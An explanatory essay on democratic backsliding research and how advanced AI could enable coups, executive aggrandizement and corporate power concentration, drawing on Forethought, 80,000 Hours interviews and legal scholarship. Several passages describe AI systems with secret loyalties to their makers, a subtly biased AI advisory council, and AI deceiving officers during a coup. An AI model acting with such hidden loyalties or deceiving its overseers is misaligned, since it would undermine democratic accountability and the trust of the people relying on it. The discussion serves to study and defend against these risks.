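# Democratic backsliding research and AI-enabled concentration of power

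## How elected leaders weaken democracy from within

Democratic backsliding is the state-led weakening or removal of institutions that sustain an existing democracy, such as fair elections, independent courts, a legislature that can refuse the executive, and a press that can criticise it. Political scientists have studied it most closely in countries where an elected president or prime minister weakened these institutions. Since 2025, people who study advanced AI have taken up this research because it shows whose cooperation a leader needs to take control of a state. The research organisation Forethought, for instance, argues that AI makes both coups and backsliding easier.

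The definition comes from Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), which aimed to make a very broad term usable. She divided backsliding into six varieties and asked which had become rarer since the Cold War.

| Variety | What happens | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Classic coup d'état | Soldiers or other state elites illegally oust the executive, with no promise to hand power back | Falling |
| Executive coup | An elected leader suspends the constitution in one sweep to take full power | Falling |
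| Election-day fraud | Officials stuff ballot boxes or falsify the count | Falling |
| Promissory coup | Plotters oust an elected government in the name of democracy and promise new elections | Persisting, as a growing share of all coups |
| Executive aggrandizement | An elected leader weakens checks on executive power one by one, through votes, laws and decrees | Rising |
| Strategic election manipulation | A government tilts the contest long before polling day, for example by packing the electoral commission or keeping rivals off the ballot | Rising |

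Five elected leaders carried out executive coups in the 1990s, in Peru, Armenia, Belarus, Zambia and Haiti. From 2000 to 2013, Niger was the only democracy to suffer one. The share of successful coups that were promissory rose from 35 percent before 1990 to 85 percent afterwards, but plotters rarely keep their promise to restore democracy. Of the twelve promissory coups that succeeded in democracies between 1990 and 2012, Bermeo found that only Lesotho's was followed by a substantial improvement in political rights. The plotters or their favoured candidates won half of the post-coup elections that Western observers rated acceptable.

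Many later authors do not count coups as backsliding. *Backsliding*, Haggard and Kaufman's comparison of sixteen countries, excludes both military and executive coups and limits the term to "the incremental erosion of democratic institutions, rules and norms" by duly elected governments. In their account, a leader can weaken democracy by attacking elections, political rights and civil liberties, or horizontal checks, meaning the power of courts, legislatures and other public bodies to stop the executive. They call the result erosion if the country stays democratic with weaker institutions, and reversion to authoritarian rule if it also loses free and fair elections. The definition affects the evidence on recovery, since a country that has removed a junta needs different repairs from one whose elected government rewrote the laws. Executive aggrandizement counts as backsliding under both definitions,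 and Turkey is Bermeo's main example of it.

### Turkey, law by law

Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's Justice and Development Party, the AKP, won the 2002 election by a wide margin and increased its share of the vote in 2007 and again in 2011. Its majority let it pass more than five hundred new laws in its first two years. In 2004 the government revised the penal code so that prosecutors could charge journalists for discussing any subject that state authorities considered controversial. It then introduced defamation laws, which according to Bermeo the state and Erdoğan personally used widely against critics. Later laws made it easier to block websites and identify internet users. Critical reporting also put media owners' other businesses at risk, because many Turkish outlets belong to holding companies that depend on government contracts. During the Gezi Park protests of 2013 alone, more than eighty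 journalists lost their jobs.

In 2010 Turkish voters approved two dozen constitutional changes in a single referendum. One let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges of the Constitutional Court. Erdoğan was prime minister at the time and became president four years later. In 2014 parliament passed a law that let the justice minister appoint members of the High Council of Judges directly and control the board that disciplines judges. Within six months, Bermeo reports, more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts. Another law allowed the national intelligence agency, whose head the president appoints, to collect documents and data from any entity in Turkey without a judge's permission.

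Elected officials with a strong mandate made all of these changes by vote or statute, and each change made the next one easier. A government that has chosen most of the constitutional judges has less to fear from them when it passes a law on disciplining all other judges. There were also reasonable arguments for some of the measures, which reduced the power of military and civilian elites with poor democratic credentials. Even critics conceded that these measures had a "democratizing edge".

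In July 2016, after the events covered in Bermeo's essay, soldiers in Turkey attempted a coup of the older kind and failed. Levitsky and Ziblatt (2018), in *How Democracies Die*, describe how Erdoğan used the opportunity: a state of emergency, a purge of some 100,000 public officials, more than 50,000 arrests and, in April 2017, a constitutional amendment that "demolished checks on presidential authority". The varieties in the table can therefore lead to one another, as when this failed coup gave an elected government a reason to do in months what it had previously done over years.

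### Why opposition fragments

A coup is obvious on the day it happens, but few people outside politics notice when a law changes the make-up of an electoral commission. Bermeo thinks such changes are often too arcane to bring crowds out, and that those who do notice are easy to discredit. Judges and journalists who protest look like interested parties, and the government can call them relics of a failed old order. It can call civic groups with foreign funding the tools of foreign powers, and each group ends up defending its own interests.

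Elected leaders who weaken democracy are harder to oppose when they have a popular mandate. In Ecuador, 82 percent of voters backed President Rafael Correa's proposal for a constitutional assembly, and 64 percent approved the constitution it wrote, so anyone who objected was objecting to the voters' decision. Foreign governments have a similar difficulty, because pressure on an elected legislature looks like an insult to the country's sovereignty. Bad intent is also hard to prove, because established democracies often change their electoral and media laws too.

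Haggard and Kaufman go further and treat the small steps themselves as a cause of backsliding. An executive tests one limit, meets little resistance, and tests the next with more power than before, while the public becomes disoriented. Levitsky and Ziblatt cite a 2011 Latinobarómetro survey in which 51 percent of Venezuelans rated their country 8 or higher on a 10-point scale of how democratic it was. By then Hugo Chávez's government had packed the supreme court, closed a major television station and abolished presidential term limits. Levitsky and Ziblatt interpret the high ratings as confusion, but they could equally reflect approval, since many of those respondents had voted for Chávez and may have thought his changes democratic. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. This matters because better information would help only if people were confused.

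### Gatekeepers, norms and captured referees

Levitsky and Ziblatt start earlier than Bermeo, with how such leaders reach office. Building on the work of political scientist Juan Linz, they propose four warning signs: a politician rejects the rules of democracy, denies the legitimacy of opponents, tolerates or encourages violence, or shows they are willing to curtail the civil liberties of opponents and the media. They consider even one sign enough for concern. They assign the duty to act mainly to political parties, which they call democracy's gatekeepers, and much less to voters.

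*How Democracies Die* uses Belgium as its model for how mainstream parties should treat authoritarians. In 1936, two authoritarian parties won almost a fifth of the vote. The Catholic Party shared some of their ideology, but it declared any cooperation with the larger one, the Rex Party, incompatible with membership and screened its own candidates for sympathisers. The book's opposite case is Venezuela, where former president Rafael Caldera spoke up in congress for the rebels' cause after Hugo Chávez led a failed coup in 1992. Caldera won the presidency in 1993 and dropped the charges against Chávez, who was elected president in 1998.

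The test works best on politicians with a track record. But Viktor Orbán governed Hungary democratically from 1998 to 2002, and Levitsky and Ziblatt themselves call his authoritarian turn after 2010 "a genuine surprise".

*How Democracies Die* argues that a constitution alone gives little protection once a would-be authoritarian is in office, because every constitution has gaps and can be read in conflicting ways. Argentina copied two-thirds of its 1853 text from the American constitution and still had rigged elections, coups and Juan Perón's autocratic rule. The book argues that two unwritten norms fill the gaps. Mutual toleration means accepting that rivals who play by constitutional rules have an equal right to compete and govern. Institutional forbearance means not using a legal power to the full when doing so would damage the democratic system. The book compares a lack of forbearance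 to a work-to-rule strike, in which employees do exactly what their contracts require and the workplace stops functioning. When Perón took office in 1946, his allies in congress broke this norm by using their legal power to impeach three hostile supreme court justices and make room for loyalists.

This part of the theory is harder to test than the rest because Levitsky and Ziblatt reason largely from democracies that broke down, and such cases cannot show how often norms decay without a breakdown. Their emphasis has also shifted. A New Republic review of their later book, *Tyranny of the Minority*, observed that they had treated the US Constitution as an imperfect but "brilliant document" in 2018, but now saw it as a source of the trouble because it magnifies the power of an authoritarian minority.

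Their account of what elected autocrats do next has held up better. They compare it to fixing a soccer match by capturing the referees, sidelining the other side's best players, and then rewriting the rules. The referees are courts, prosecutors, police, tax offices and regulators. A government that controls them can protect itself and its friends from investigation and use the same agencies to pursue opponents. It usually gains control by quietly dismissing civil servants and replacing them with loyalists. In Hungary, Orbán's government installed allies in the prosecution service and the state audit office, enlarged the Constitutional Court from eight judges to fifteen, and changed the nomination rules so that his party, Fidesz, could fill the new seats alone.

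Elected leaders next target their opponents, and financial pressure or bribery is often more effective than prison. In 2009 the Turkish authorities fined the Doğan media group nearly $2.5 billion for tax evasion, and the group had to sell two large newspapers and a television station, which pro-government businessmen bought. In Peru the intelligence adviser Vladimiro Montesinos paid the owners of one television channel about $12 million for control of its news. He boasted on tape that he met the heads of the networks every day at 12:30 to plan the evening news. Controlling the media in these ways takes a lot of labour and many accomplices.

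Leaders then entrench their advantage with new rules. Fidesz used its two-thirds majority to redraw districts and adopt an electoral system that favoured the largest party. Its share of the vote fell from 53 percent in 2010 to 44.5 percent in 2014, but it kept its two-thirds majority.

The soccer match comparison is more useful as a list of what a leader must control than as a strict order of events. In Turkey, the press law came six years before the referendum on the courts, and the Doğan fine came one year before the referendum. Not every such leader has a plan, either. Alberto Fujimori took office in Peru in 1990 with few allies and only vague ideas. He sent congress 126 decrees at once, and congress repealed or diluted the most important ones. After months of escalation, he dissolved congress in the executive coup of 1992.

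### Whether voters can undo the damage

Bermeo ended her essay hopefully, arguing that executive aggrandizement leaves some elections and institutions standing, which opponents can use to regain power. The abstract makes the firmer claim that the current mix of backsliding is "more easily reversible" than the old one. Bermeo had two recent examples in late 2015. In Venezuela, the opposition had just won a supermajority in the legislature. In Ecuador, after mass protests and defeats in local elections, Correa had announced that he would not run again in 2017.

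In 2017 the Venezuelan government of Nicolás Maduro, Chávez's successor, set up a single-party constituent assembly that usurped the legislature's powers. Levitsky and Ziblatt write that only then did observers widely recognise the country as an autocracy. The opposition had won control of the legislature, but the government already controlled the other state institutions. Chávez had enlarged the supreme court in 2004, and over the next nine years it did not rule against the government once.

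Ecuador's experience supports Bermeo's argument. Correa left office in 2017, and in a 2018 referendum voters restored the presidential term limits that his party's legislators had abolished. Researchers at V-Dem, a University of Gothenburg project that rates the world's political systems, later counted Ecuador among eight countries that had stopped and reversed their democratic decline, according to Democracy Digest's *International support can fuel democratic resurgence*.

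Hungary is the most important new case. On 12 April 2026, after sixteen years in power, Orbán lost to Péter Magyar and conceded that night. Axios' *Earthquake in Hungary* (2026) recounts that Magyar, a former Fidesz insider, had broken with Orbán only two years earlier. D-Hub's *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a review from a network of democracy activists, gives the final result as 55.3 percent of the vote and 141 of 199 seats for Magyar's party, Tisza, and 36.7 percent and 52 seats for Fidesz. OSW's *Elections in Hungary* (2026) explains that an electoral system that rewards the winner turned Tisza's clear majority of votes into a parliamentary majority large enough to change the constitution. Fidesz itself had written rules to favour the largest party.

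That majority made a fast but awkward reversal possible. *Ungarn* (Heitzer 2026), a report on Magyar's first hundred days, describes the prime minister dismantling Orbán's system with Orbán's own methods and forcing Orbán's appointees, including the head of state, out of office. D-Hub asks how much latitude defenders of democracy should give Tisza while it does this, and whether Tisza will then reform the rules that give so much power to a bare majority of voters. Tisza has promised to draft a new constitution over twelve to eighteen months, followed by a referendum.

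In Poland, a new government attempted the same task without such power. The Law and Justice party lost office in 2023, but its ally, President Andrzej Duda, could veto the new government's bills, and the Constitutional Tribunal that the party had packed obstructed efforts to depoliticise the media. According to *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025), a new government that follows due process leaves the old appointees in place for years, while one that breaks the rules to remove them weakens the rule of law it came to restore.

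V-Dem uses "autocratization" for any substantial decline in democracy, including an autocracy that grows harsher, and "U-turn" for a decline that leads into a recovery. The published version of *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo et al., 2024) reports that more than half of autocratization episodes since 1900 became U-turns. That figure includes countries that were never democratic. For declines that began in democracies, a V-Dem Institute policy brief puts the share at 46 percent, with the U-turn coming on average within five years of the start of the decline.

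Bianchi and colleagues found that nearly 90 percent of countries that had gone from democracy to authoritarian rule and back since 1994 failed to hold their regained level of democracy for five years, whereas most had managed it before then. The researchers blame loyalists and laws left over from the old government, a harsher climate for democracy worldwide, and new leaders who find inherited powers convenient. In Zambia, for example, President Hakainde Hichilema, whom his predecessor had jailed on trumped-up treason charges, won the 2021 election after promising to govern by the rules. The researchers write that his government has since stopped opposition parties from organising and introduced an intrusive cybercrime law.

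Both findings can be true, because one counts how often countries turn back toward democracy and the other counts how many of those recoveries last. Bermeo's claim holds up well for removing a leader, but it looks much weaker for repairing what the leader changed. Hungary cannot pass the five-year test before 2031.

### How much decline there is

All of these rates depend on people scoring how democratic each country is each year. V-Dem draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts, and its main index runs from 0 to 1, combining the quality of elections with checks on the executive and the rule of law. Using these scores, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) finds that 44 countries were autocratizing in 2025, up from 12 in 2005, and 18 were democratizing, down from 27. Ten of the 18 are U-turns. The severity of the decline depends on whether the average is taken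 across countries or people. The average across countries is back at its 1995 level, a tenth below its 2012 peak. The average across people, which gives India and the United States heavy weight, is back at its 1978 level.

In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued that experts' democracy scores might have fallen partly because the experts, who read every year that democracy is in crisis, had begun to score more harshly. They looked at indicators that need little judgement, such as how often governments lose elections, and found much less deterioration than the expert scores show. V-Dem's researchers replied that such indicators cover only part of democracy, mainly elections, and miss the subtler methods that leaders now prefer. They also said they had checked for growing pessimism among the experts and found little sign of it.

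Simple counts of democracies are also less alarming. Kaufman (2025), co-author of *Backsliding*, cites a finding that the share of liberal democracies fell from 24 to 19 percent after 2010, while the share of democracies of all kinds stayed close to its record high. He accepts that outright collapse is rare, but objects that such counts leave out the much larger number of episodes in which a democracy gets worse and remains a democracy.

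The United States shows how expert ratings and indicators built on election results can give different pictures of the same country. Nord and colleagues report that it lost its standing as a liberal democracy in 2025, for the first time in over fifty years, and that their measure of legislative constraints on the president fell by a third in one year. Its electoral scores stayed stable, and an indicator built on election results would have missed almost all of this change. But how far a legislature constrains a president is also the kind of judgement that an expert's mood could affect. Hungary is another case where election results leave out much of what happened. A count of defeated incumbents treats 2026 as an ordinary change of government and misses the years in which Fidesz was filling the Constitutional Court.

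## Forethought's case that AI makes coups and backsliding easier

Erdoğan, Orbán and Chávez all needed many people to cooperate, including legislators to pass new laws, officials to apply them and police to enforce them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from this dependence. Even dictators are limited by their need for cooperation, because the people they rely on can refuse, stall or strike. The paper's central claim is that advanced AI could do these people's work, so whoever controlled the AI would need far less cooperation.

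Forethought's case concerns AI that is better than top human experts at the skills that matter for taking power, such as weapons development, political strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can also control robots. Forethought considers heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects most likely to misuse it, and names three risk factors. The first is singular loyalty, where an AI workforce obeys one person or small group over the law or any institution. The second is secret loyalty, where a system appears to serve its institution but secretly works for someone else, most plausibly an executive of the company that built it. The third is exclusive access, where only a few people can use the most capable systems.

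Exclusive access can come about in two ways. First, the number of leading AI projects may shrink because training costs keep rising, the first project to automate its own research pulls ahead, or a government merges the projects for security reasons. Second, access may narrow inside a project. Its leaders may restrict dangerous capabilities for good reasons but exempt themselves, and they need fewer human researchers once AI can do the research.

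Much of Forethought's argument is that a commander, a developer with secretly loyal systems or a skilled hacker could use military AI to carry out a coup that human soldiers would refuse to join. A shorter part covers coups and backsliding that need no military AI, and draws on Bermeo and on Haggard and Kaufman.

### Turmoil, and revenue that does not come from citizens

Forethought first lists four ways AI could raise the risk of backsliding whoever is in office. Two of them, cheaper enforcement of existing laws and staff who never refuse an order, depend on AI inside the civil service. The other two concern society as a whole.

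AI could make coups and backsliding easier by causing turmoil. It could lead to mass job losses, sharpen rivalry between states and create new quarrels, for instance over whether AI systems deserve rights. Forethought cites research that links turmoil to coups and backsliding, but does not estimate how much AI would add. Turmoil can also bring down a leader who is weakening democracy, so it gives everyone in politics more to win or lose and does not always favour the incumbent.

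The other is a change in where governments get their money. Political scientists use the term "resource curse" to describe how governments of countries rich in oil or minerals often become less accountable because they can live off the resource instead of taxing their citizens. Luke Drago's essay *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) applied the idea to AI. If AI replaces most workers, income from wages shrinks, and the state comes to rely on taxing AI companies. The government then loses its financial reason to keep citizens healthy, educated and content, and citizens lose the power to hurt it by striking. Forethought adds that a democracy that became less accountable could turn into a regime that mixes democratic and autocratic elements, and research finds that coups are more likely in such regimes.

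Norway is a counterexample, since it has a great deal of oil and a healthy democracy. Hadshar discussed two possible explanations in a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation. One is that Norway already had strong institutions when the oil money arrived, which would be good news for today's democracies. The other is that Norway depends less on oil. By her rough figures, oil supplies about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway, 70 percent in the Gulf states and 90 percent in Equatorial Guinea. Hadshar expects nearly all revenue to come from AI eventually, so if the second explanation is right, strong institutions might not be enough.

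The analogy is also weaker because an AI company, unlike an oilfield, can lobby, fund a candidate or threaten to move abroad. A state that relied on AI companies for revenue might therefore ignore its voters but still have to obey its largest taxpayers, which is a different danger from an all-powerful president. The resource curse also explains only some cases of backsliding. Venezuela has oil, but democracy eroded in Hungary and Turkey without it.

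Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objected that pensioners and the unemployed produce little but can still vote, because democracies came to value giving everyone a say. Hadshar agreed that such values matter but did not want to rely on them alone. Most people do not live in democracies, and she thinks beliefs could change quickly once AI produces much of what people read. She expects governments to redistribute some of the wealth, but a citizen who lives on state payments has less leverage than one whose labour the state needs.

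### Strategy, propaganda and the appearance of victory

Exclusive access to AI would help a particular leader. Forethought imagines a head of state with a huge, skilled AI workforce that helps them win elections by large margins, spread targeted disinformation, form alliances, find legal loopholes and dismantle checks on their power, while keeping each step deniable. Bermeo described a similar process in Turkey, where many small, often technical changes added up. Such changes take legal drafting and careful timing, and AI could supply both cheaply.

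It is less clear that such leaders ever lacked good advice. Orbán's party had a two-thirds majority and consolidated power without AI. Fujimori lacked votes in Peru's congress, and a better strategist could have helped him only by finding him allies. AI advice would also give a leader an advantage only if the opposition had nothing comparable. If both sides had equally good AI, a government's lawyers would find more loopholes and its opponents would spot more of them in time.

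There is little evidence on AI propaganda. In an August 2025 AXRP interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson recalled an experiment in which University of Zurich researchers had AI systems argue with users of a Reddit forum for people willing to change their minds. The AI ranked near the top of all commenters for persuasiveness. The researchers had broken the forum's rules by passing the AI off as human, and the host, Daniel Filan, did not expect them to publish the study. Persuading strangers who have asked for counterarguments is also much easier than winning a national election. Davidson expected AI to become good at political strategy later than at persuasion, because political plans, unlike code or mathematics, give no quick, clear feedback to train on.

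Others who study AI and democracy no longer see propaganda as the main worry. In *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, Jackson and Woolley (2025) note that observers had braced for generative AI's effect on the 2024 elections, and urge them to turn to longer-term risks. Tech Policy Press' *AI inequality and democratic backsliding* similarly argues that the focus on misinformation may oversimplify matters and that who owns the technology is more fundamental.

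Deception during a coup is different because it has to work on far fewer people, and only briefly. Forethought relies here on the political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. As Davidson summarised it for AXRP, soldiers want to avoid bloodshed and to be on the winning side, so each acts on what they think the others will do. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. Some call the senior officers together, declare that everyone present supports the coup, and wait for objections, which nobody dares to raise. A small minority can win this way even if most soldiers dislike the coup. AI offers new ways to create the same impression. A plotter could hack military communications, or control an AI adviser that most officers consult and have it tell them all at once that the coup has broad support.

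### Where erosion becomes a coup

Forethought combines these pieces in a short fictional scenario. A head of state cites national security and moves all frontier AI development into a new government agency. He alone can use its AI workforce, which is superhuman at political strategy, persuasion and legal analysis. His party wins landslide victories with carefully targeted messages. He puts the population under surveillance, takes selected opponents to court, and carries out a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that he blames on a foreign power. He uses the attack to justify emergency powers. Eventually he dissolves the legislature and replaces it with a body of his own, and nobody can meaningfully oppose him.

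Most of this is executive aggrandizement. Founding an agency, winning elections and suing opponents can all be legal, and elected leaders have used courts and emergency powers in similar ways without AI. Staging the cyberattack is a serious crime, but the legislature could still remove him if it learned the attack was staged. His actions become an executive coup when he dissolves the legislature.

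Forethought's fictional leader seems to need the last step, the coup, least, because his party already controls the legislature. Orbán never staged a coup. He left elections in place and lost one in 2026. A coup would remove the possibility of the fictional leader losing in the same way.

Davidson uses the term more loosely. He told AXRP that an executive coup is a "much more fuzzy concept" than a military one, because a leader removes checks one by one and at some point observers decide that the old order has gone. His best example is Venezuela, where much of what happened is what Bermeo calls executive aggrandizement. His estimates of the likelihood of an executive coup may therefore include slow takeovers that she would not call coups.

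Bermeo found that abrupt seizures of power were giving way to slow erosion, whereas Forethought argues that AI could bring abrupt seizures back, even in established democracies. According to Forethought, mature democracies rarely suffer military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A trend that depends on soldiers' loyalty is weak evidence about an army of machines, so the two claims are compatible. Research on backsliding shows how far a leader can get by legal means and whose help this takes. It also cannot show that AI-enabled coups are likely, because the claim that AI could replace those helpers rests on forecasts about technology.

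### Takeovers that the concept leaves out

Backsliding is led by the state, so it does not include a company seizing power. Davidson calls this a "corporate coup" and admits that it has little precedent. The closest cases he could name were coups that rich American companies helped arrange in poor countries, the original "banana republics". He says arms manufacturers have not tried it because they need soldiers to use the weapons and because several rival companies supply any large army. He thinks AI could remove both obstacles if weapons no longer needed soldiers and one company's AI designed most of them.

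In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a slower outcome that also fits the concept badly. She imagined a future United States that still holds elections. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates, increasingly with the help of AI from large technology companies, and the people chosen tend to approve of those companies. Hardly anyone has a job, so candidates compete to offer the most generous state payments. Voters are content because they are getting richer. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what people believe.

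*Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's written introduction to the subject for 80,000 Hours, gives a fictional example of how such influence might work. By 2032, AI companies supply most of the US government's tax revenue, and a council of officials and AI executives runs the country's AI development. The president proposes to block a merger between two of the companies. The council generates economic models that predict collapse and China overtaking the United States, and the proposal is quietly dropped. The council's AI systems are subtly biased towards the company that built them, but less advanced models cannot detect this.

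In both stories, elections continue and courts are not packed. The institutions whose removal would count as backsliding remain, but fewer decisions depend on them. Jackson and Woolley similarly warn that AI may worsen existing trends toward concentrated wealth and power, "preserving only the façade of democracy". Neither this danger nor two others they list, AI that replaces political communication and the economic decline of trustworthy media, requires superhuman AI. Hadshar's scenario, by contrast, depends on AI replacing most human work, and she said that she would not be very worried about extreme concentration of power if AI stayed at its late-2025 level.

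### How likely, and the main objections

Davidson has estimated the risk at least twice. In a July 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, he guessed that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States within thirty years was about 10 percent. He put the risk from political trends without AI at around 2 percent. He expected AI to improve quickly, saw no interest in regulating AI companies, and thought the country was doing a poor job of constraining its president.

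A month later, he repeated the 10 percent estimate on the AXRP podcast and called it "very made up". He thought it fairly likely that a few companies would build superintelligent AI and that their leaders would use it to gain some extra influence. He thought it less likely that an executive would do something egregious, such as planting a secret loyalty, and that the plan would then work. He suggested 40 percent for each of these last two steps, which together give 16 percent before any allowance for the earlier steps. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, since a president could also attempt a coup. The figure is one researcher's judgement, and he cited no count of past cases to support it.

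Filan asked why other people would not use their own AI to stop a coup. If the leader had exclusive access to the best AI, they would have nothing as good. Davidson replied that even without exclusive access, the leader would still control official channels. An opponent's AI can analyse and advise, but it cannot command the army's robots or exercise a ministry's legal powers. This reply is most convincing once a government has automated much of its work. Before then, officials with their own good AI could do a great deal to resist.

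Another objection, raised by Qureshi, is that armies buy new technology slowly. Hadshar agreed, but pointed to the Manhattan Project, which took only a few years under the pressure of war. She worries more about a long period of slow adoption than about a steady pace, because an army that suddenly has to hurry will have little practice checking AI systems.

Filan also suggested that plotters might be afraid of their own AI, since an executive who can train an AI to hide its true loyalty has reason to suspect that it is hiding other aims from him too. Davidson answered that a company willing to sell the system at all has already accepted most of that risk. He conceded that a corporate coup would probably require a company to push its systems into the army faster than its rivals did, and that fear of misbehaving AI would discourage this.

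Davidson thinks AI could also make democracy safer than it is now. Governments and companies could adopt systems that follow the law and report suspicious orders, and these would be harder to intimidate than human staff. He thinks the outcome depends heavily on whose instructions AI puts first when institutions hand work over to it.

### What AI can do, and who can use it

In April 2025 Forethought wrote that AI was too limited to help significantly with a coup, but that systems better than human experts could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. AI has since improved quickly in some areas, and it now writes most of the code at the leading companies and has settled famous open problems in mathematics. The progress in coding is relevant because Forethought expects automated AI research to drive both secret loyalties and exclusive access. However, progress in coding and mathematics doesn't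 show that AI is skilled at politics or can plan a takeover.

Access to the best models was already unequal in 2025. Forethought observed that companies used new models internally for months before releasing them, and thought that safety concerns could lengthen the delay. But access is less concentrated when many employees can use and discuss an internal model than when only a chief executive can use it. Several companies were also competing for the lead. By April 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each topped the leaderboard of GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions.

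### Safeguards, and what developers' rules say

Forethought wants developers and governments to agree on rules for AI before it is capable enough to help with a coup. Under these rules, AI systems would follow the law and refuse to help anyone plant secret loyalties. No single person would command enough military AI to seize power, and armies would buy from several independent suppliers. To enforce the rules, outside auditors would search models for hidden loyalties, and security measures would apply even to a company's most senior executives. Forethought also wants companies to share strategic capabilities widely or, if necessary, only with auditors and representatives of all political parties. It wants governments to avoid merging AI development into one project unless other dangers require it.

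A leader could try to remove these safeguards, but Forethought argues that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has since tested this claim. Forethought also expects that many potential plotters would act if a chance appeared but would not spend years creating one.

A rule that AI must follow the law would help more against coups than against erosion. Dissolving a legislature is usually illegal, but Turkey's government changed its courts by referendum and statute, and an AI that only checked for legality could have drafted every clause. Forethought recognises that some misuse looks just like lawful politics, and proposes a separate rule that government AI must not serve partisan interests. That rule is much harder to apply, since almost everything an elected government does helps or harms a party. Filan pointed out that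 strict obedience to the law also has a drawback, since the United States began with an illegal act of secession. Davidson agreed that even a careful version of the law-following rule might lock in too much.

Developers have since written some of these ideas into the documents that describe how their models should behave. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic itself, concentrate power illegitimately. Anthropic argues, much as Forethought does, that past power grabs needed the cooperation of many people, and asks Claude to refuse as a soldier or official might. Claude should look beyond legality and consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, can still be held to account by courts, elections or a free press, and is acting openly. Applied well, this test could catch a lawful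 plan to pack a court, but Claude would have to make a contested political judgement.

OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, addresses some of the same issues. Its versions from late 2025 prohibit using OpenAI's models to persecute people, conduct mass surveillance or erode participation in civic processes. They also prohibit the models from writing political messages that exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group, which would rule out some of the targeted persuasion in Forethought's scenario.

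Anthropic's constitution applies to its general-use Claude models, and the company says some of its specialised models do not fully fit the document. Forethought is most concerned about exclusive access when only insiders can use a model. It asks companies to log and monitor any use of versions without the usual restrictions, or to avoid training such versions at all.

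## Officials who can refuse orders, and AI that might replace them

Forethought's most serious scenarios require AI that outperforms the best human experts. Some scholars of American law have a related worry about much less capable AI. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Alan Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that AI available now or within a few years could remove the main limit on a president's power, which he considers practical rather than constitutional. He learned how hard the federal bureaucracy is to govern while working as a junior lawyer in the Justice Department.

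His title plays on the unitary executive theory, which holds that the US Constitution gives all executive power to the president, and that the president must therefore control everyone who exercises it. The Supreme Court has moved towards this view, mostly in cases about whom a president may fire. But even a president who could fire anyone could not keep track of the decisions of nearly three million federal employees. Officials can stall, misread guidance or quietly resist, and many do not know what the president wants. In 1952 Harry Truman predicted that "nothing will happen" when Dwight Eisenhower, a general used to obedience, gave orders as president.

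### Emergencies, enforcement and a model of the president

Rozenshtein describes five ways AI could loosen this limit. Two affect what Congress and the public can find out: government messages could drown out other voices, and military AI could be too secret and too fast for outsiders to check. The other three affect what a president can order and who carries it out.

One is lasting emergency powers. American presidents gain extra powers in an emergency, some from the Constitution and some from statutes. Abraham Lincoln blockaded Southern ports on his own authority, and Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the country in 1933 under a trade law. Courts have usually deferred to such decisions. Rozenshtein thinks the real limit was that wars and crises ended. AI could help foreign attackers hit infrastructure repeatedly, so that the threat never clearly passes. In his example, an attack on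 the power grid leads the president to order AI monitoring of all network traffic and automated screening of financial transactions, and the monitoring continues after the crisis ends 48 hours later.

Much of this is already true without AI. Rozenshtein counts more than forty national emergencies in force, and the authorisation to use force that Congress passed after 9/11 still supports military operations. AI would add a steady supply of plausible reasons to declare new emergencies. If the president's own AI assessed threats, it would also help determine what counts as a threat.

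The end of enforcement discretion would affect people every day. Officials choose which violations to pursue because no government has the staff to pursue them all. The Supreme Court relied on this in *Heckler v. Chaney* and similar cases, which presume that courts cannot review a decision not to enforce. If AI can detect every violation and draft every notice, that reason disappears. Rozenshtein imagines a president ordering the Department of Homeland Security to build one system that finds everyone who has overstayed a visa and starts a case against each of them. The president could argue that this fulfills the constitutional duty to execute the laws faithfully and treats all violators alike. But Congress set harsh penalties expecting officials to ignore minor cases, so full enforcement would punish people far more than Congress intended.

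A president who enforced every law this way would show the lack of institutional forbearance that Levitsky and Ziblatt warn about. Officials choose whether to exercise forbearance, but a shortage of staff limits even those with no scruples. Once AI ends the shortage, restraint depends entirely on that choice.

Enforcing every law against everyone may also be less likely than selective enforcement, because it would anger the president's own supporters. A leader who wants to weaken opponents gains more from detecting every violation and then choosing whom to pursue. AI could give such a leader a file of real violations by every critic.

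Rozenshtein's most dramatic idea is an AI model of the president. Developers would train it on speeches, orders and social media posts, and staff would check a sample of its decisions with the president to keep it accurate. Officials would have to check their memos and proposals against it. He estimates that a president can form a view on perhaps thirty major issues. The model could supply a presidential view on matters such as wetlands permits or organic labels, which career officials now settle among themselves.

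In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Rozenshtein, the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith doubted that this would work. He asked whether a commander could have used such a model to find out if President Trump wanted a boat hit a second time during the Venezuela strikes. Rozenshtein agreed that Trump's preferences are unstable, and said AI would add least to such prominent decisions. He expects it to add most to routine rulings far from the White House, which make up nearly all of the executive branch's work by volume. For instance, a model could score every asylum application, and the White House could make the threshold as strict or lenient as it liked.

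Goldsmith also doubted that the government is competent to build this within three to five years. Rozenshtein conceded that it might take a long time, but thought that even a 10 percent more powerful president would be a big change. His one real example of such control is weak. He said in the lecture that DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, had used an AI model to classify federal employees' replies to an email about their jobs. But he told Goldsmith that he knew of DOGE's use of AI only from press reports and didn't know how far it got.

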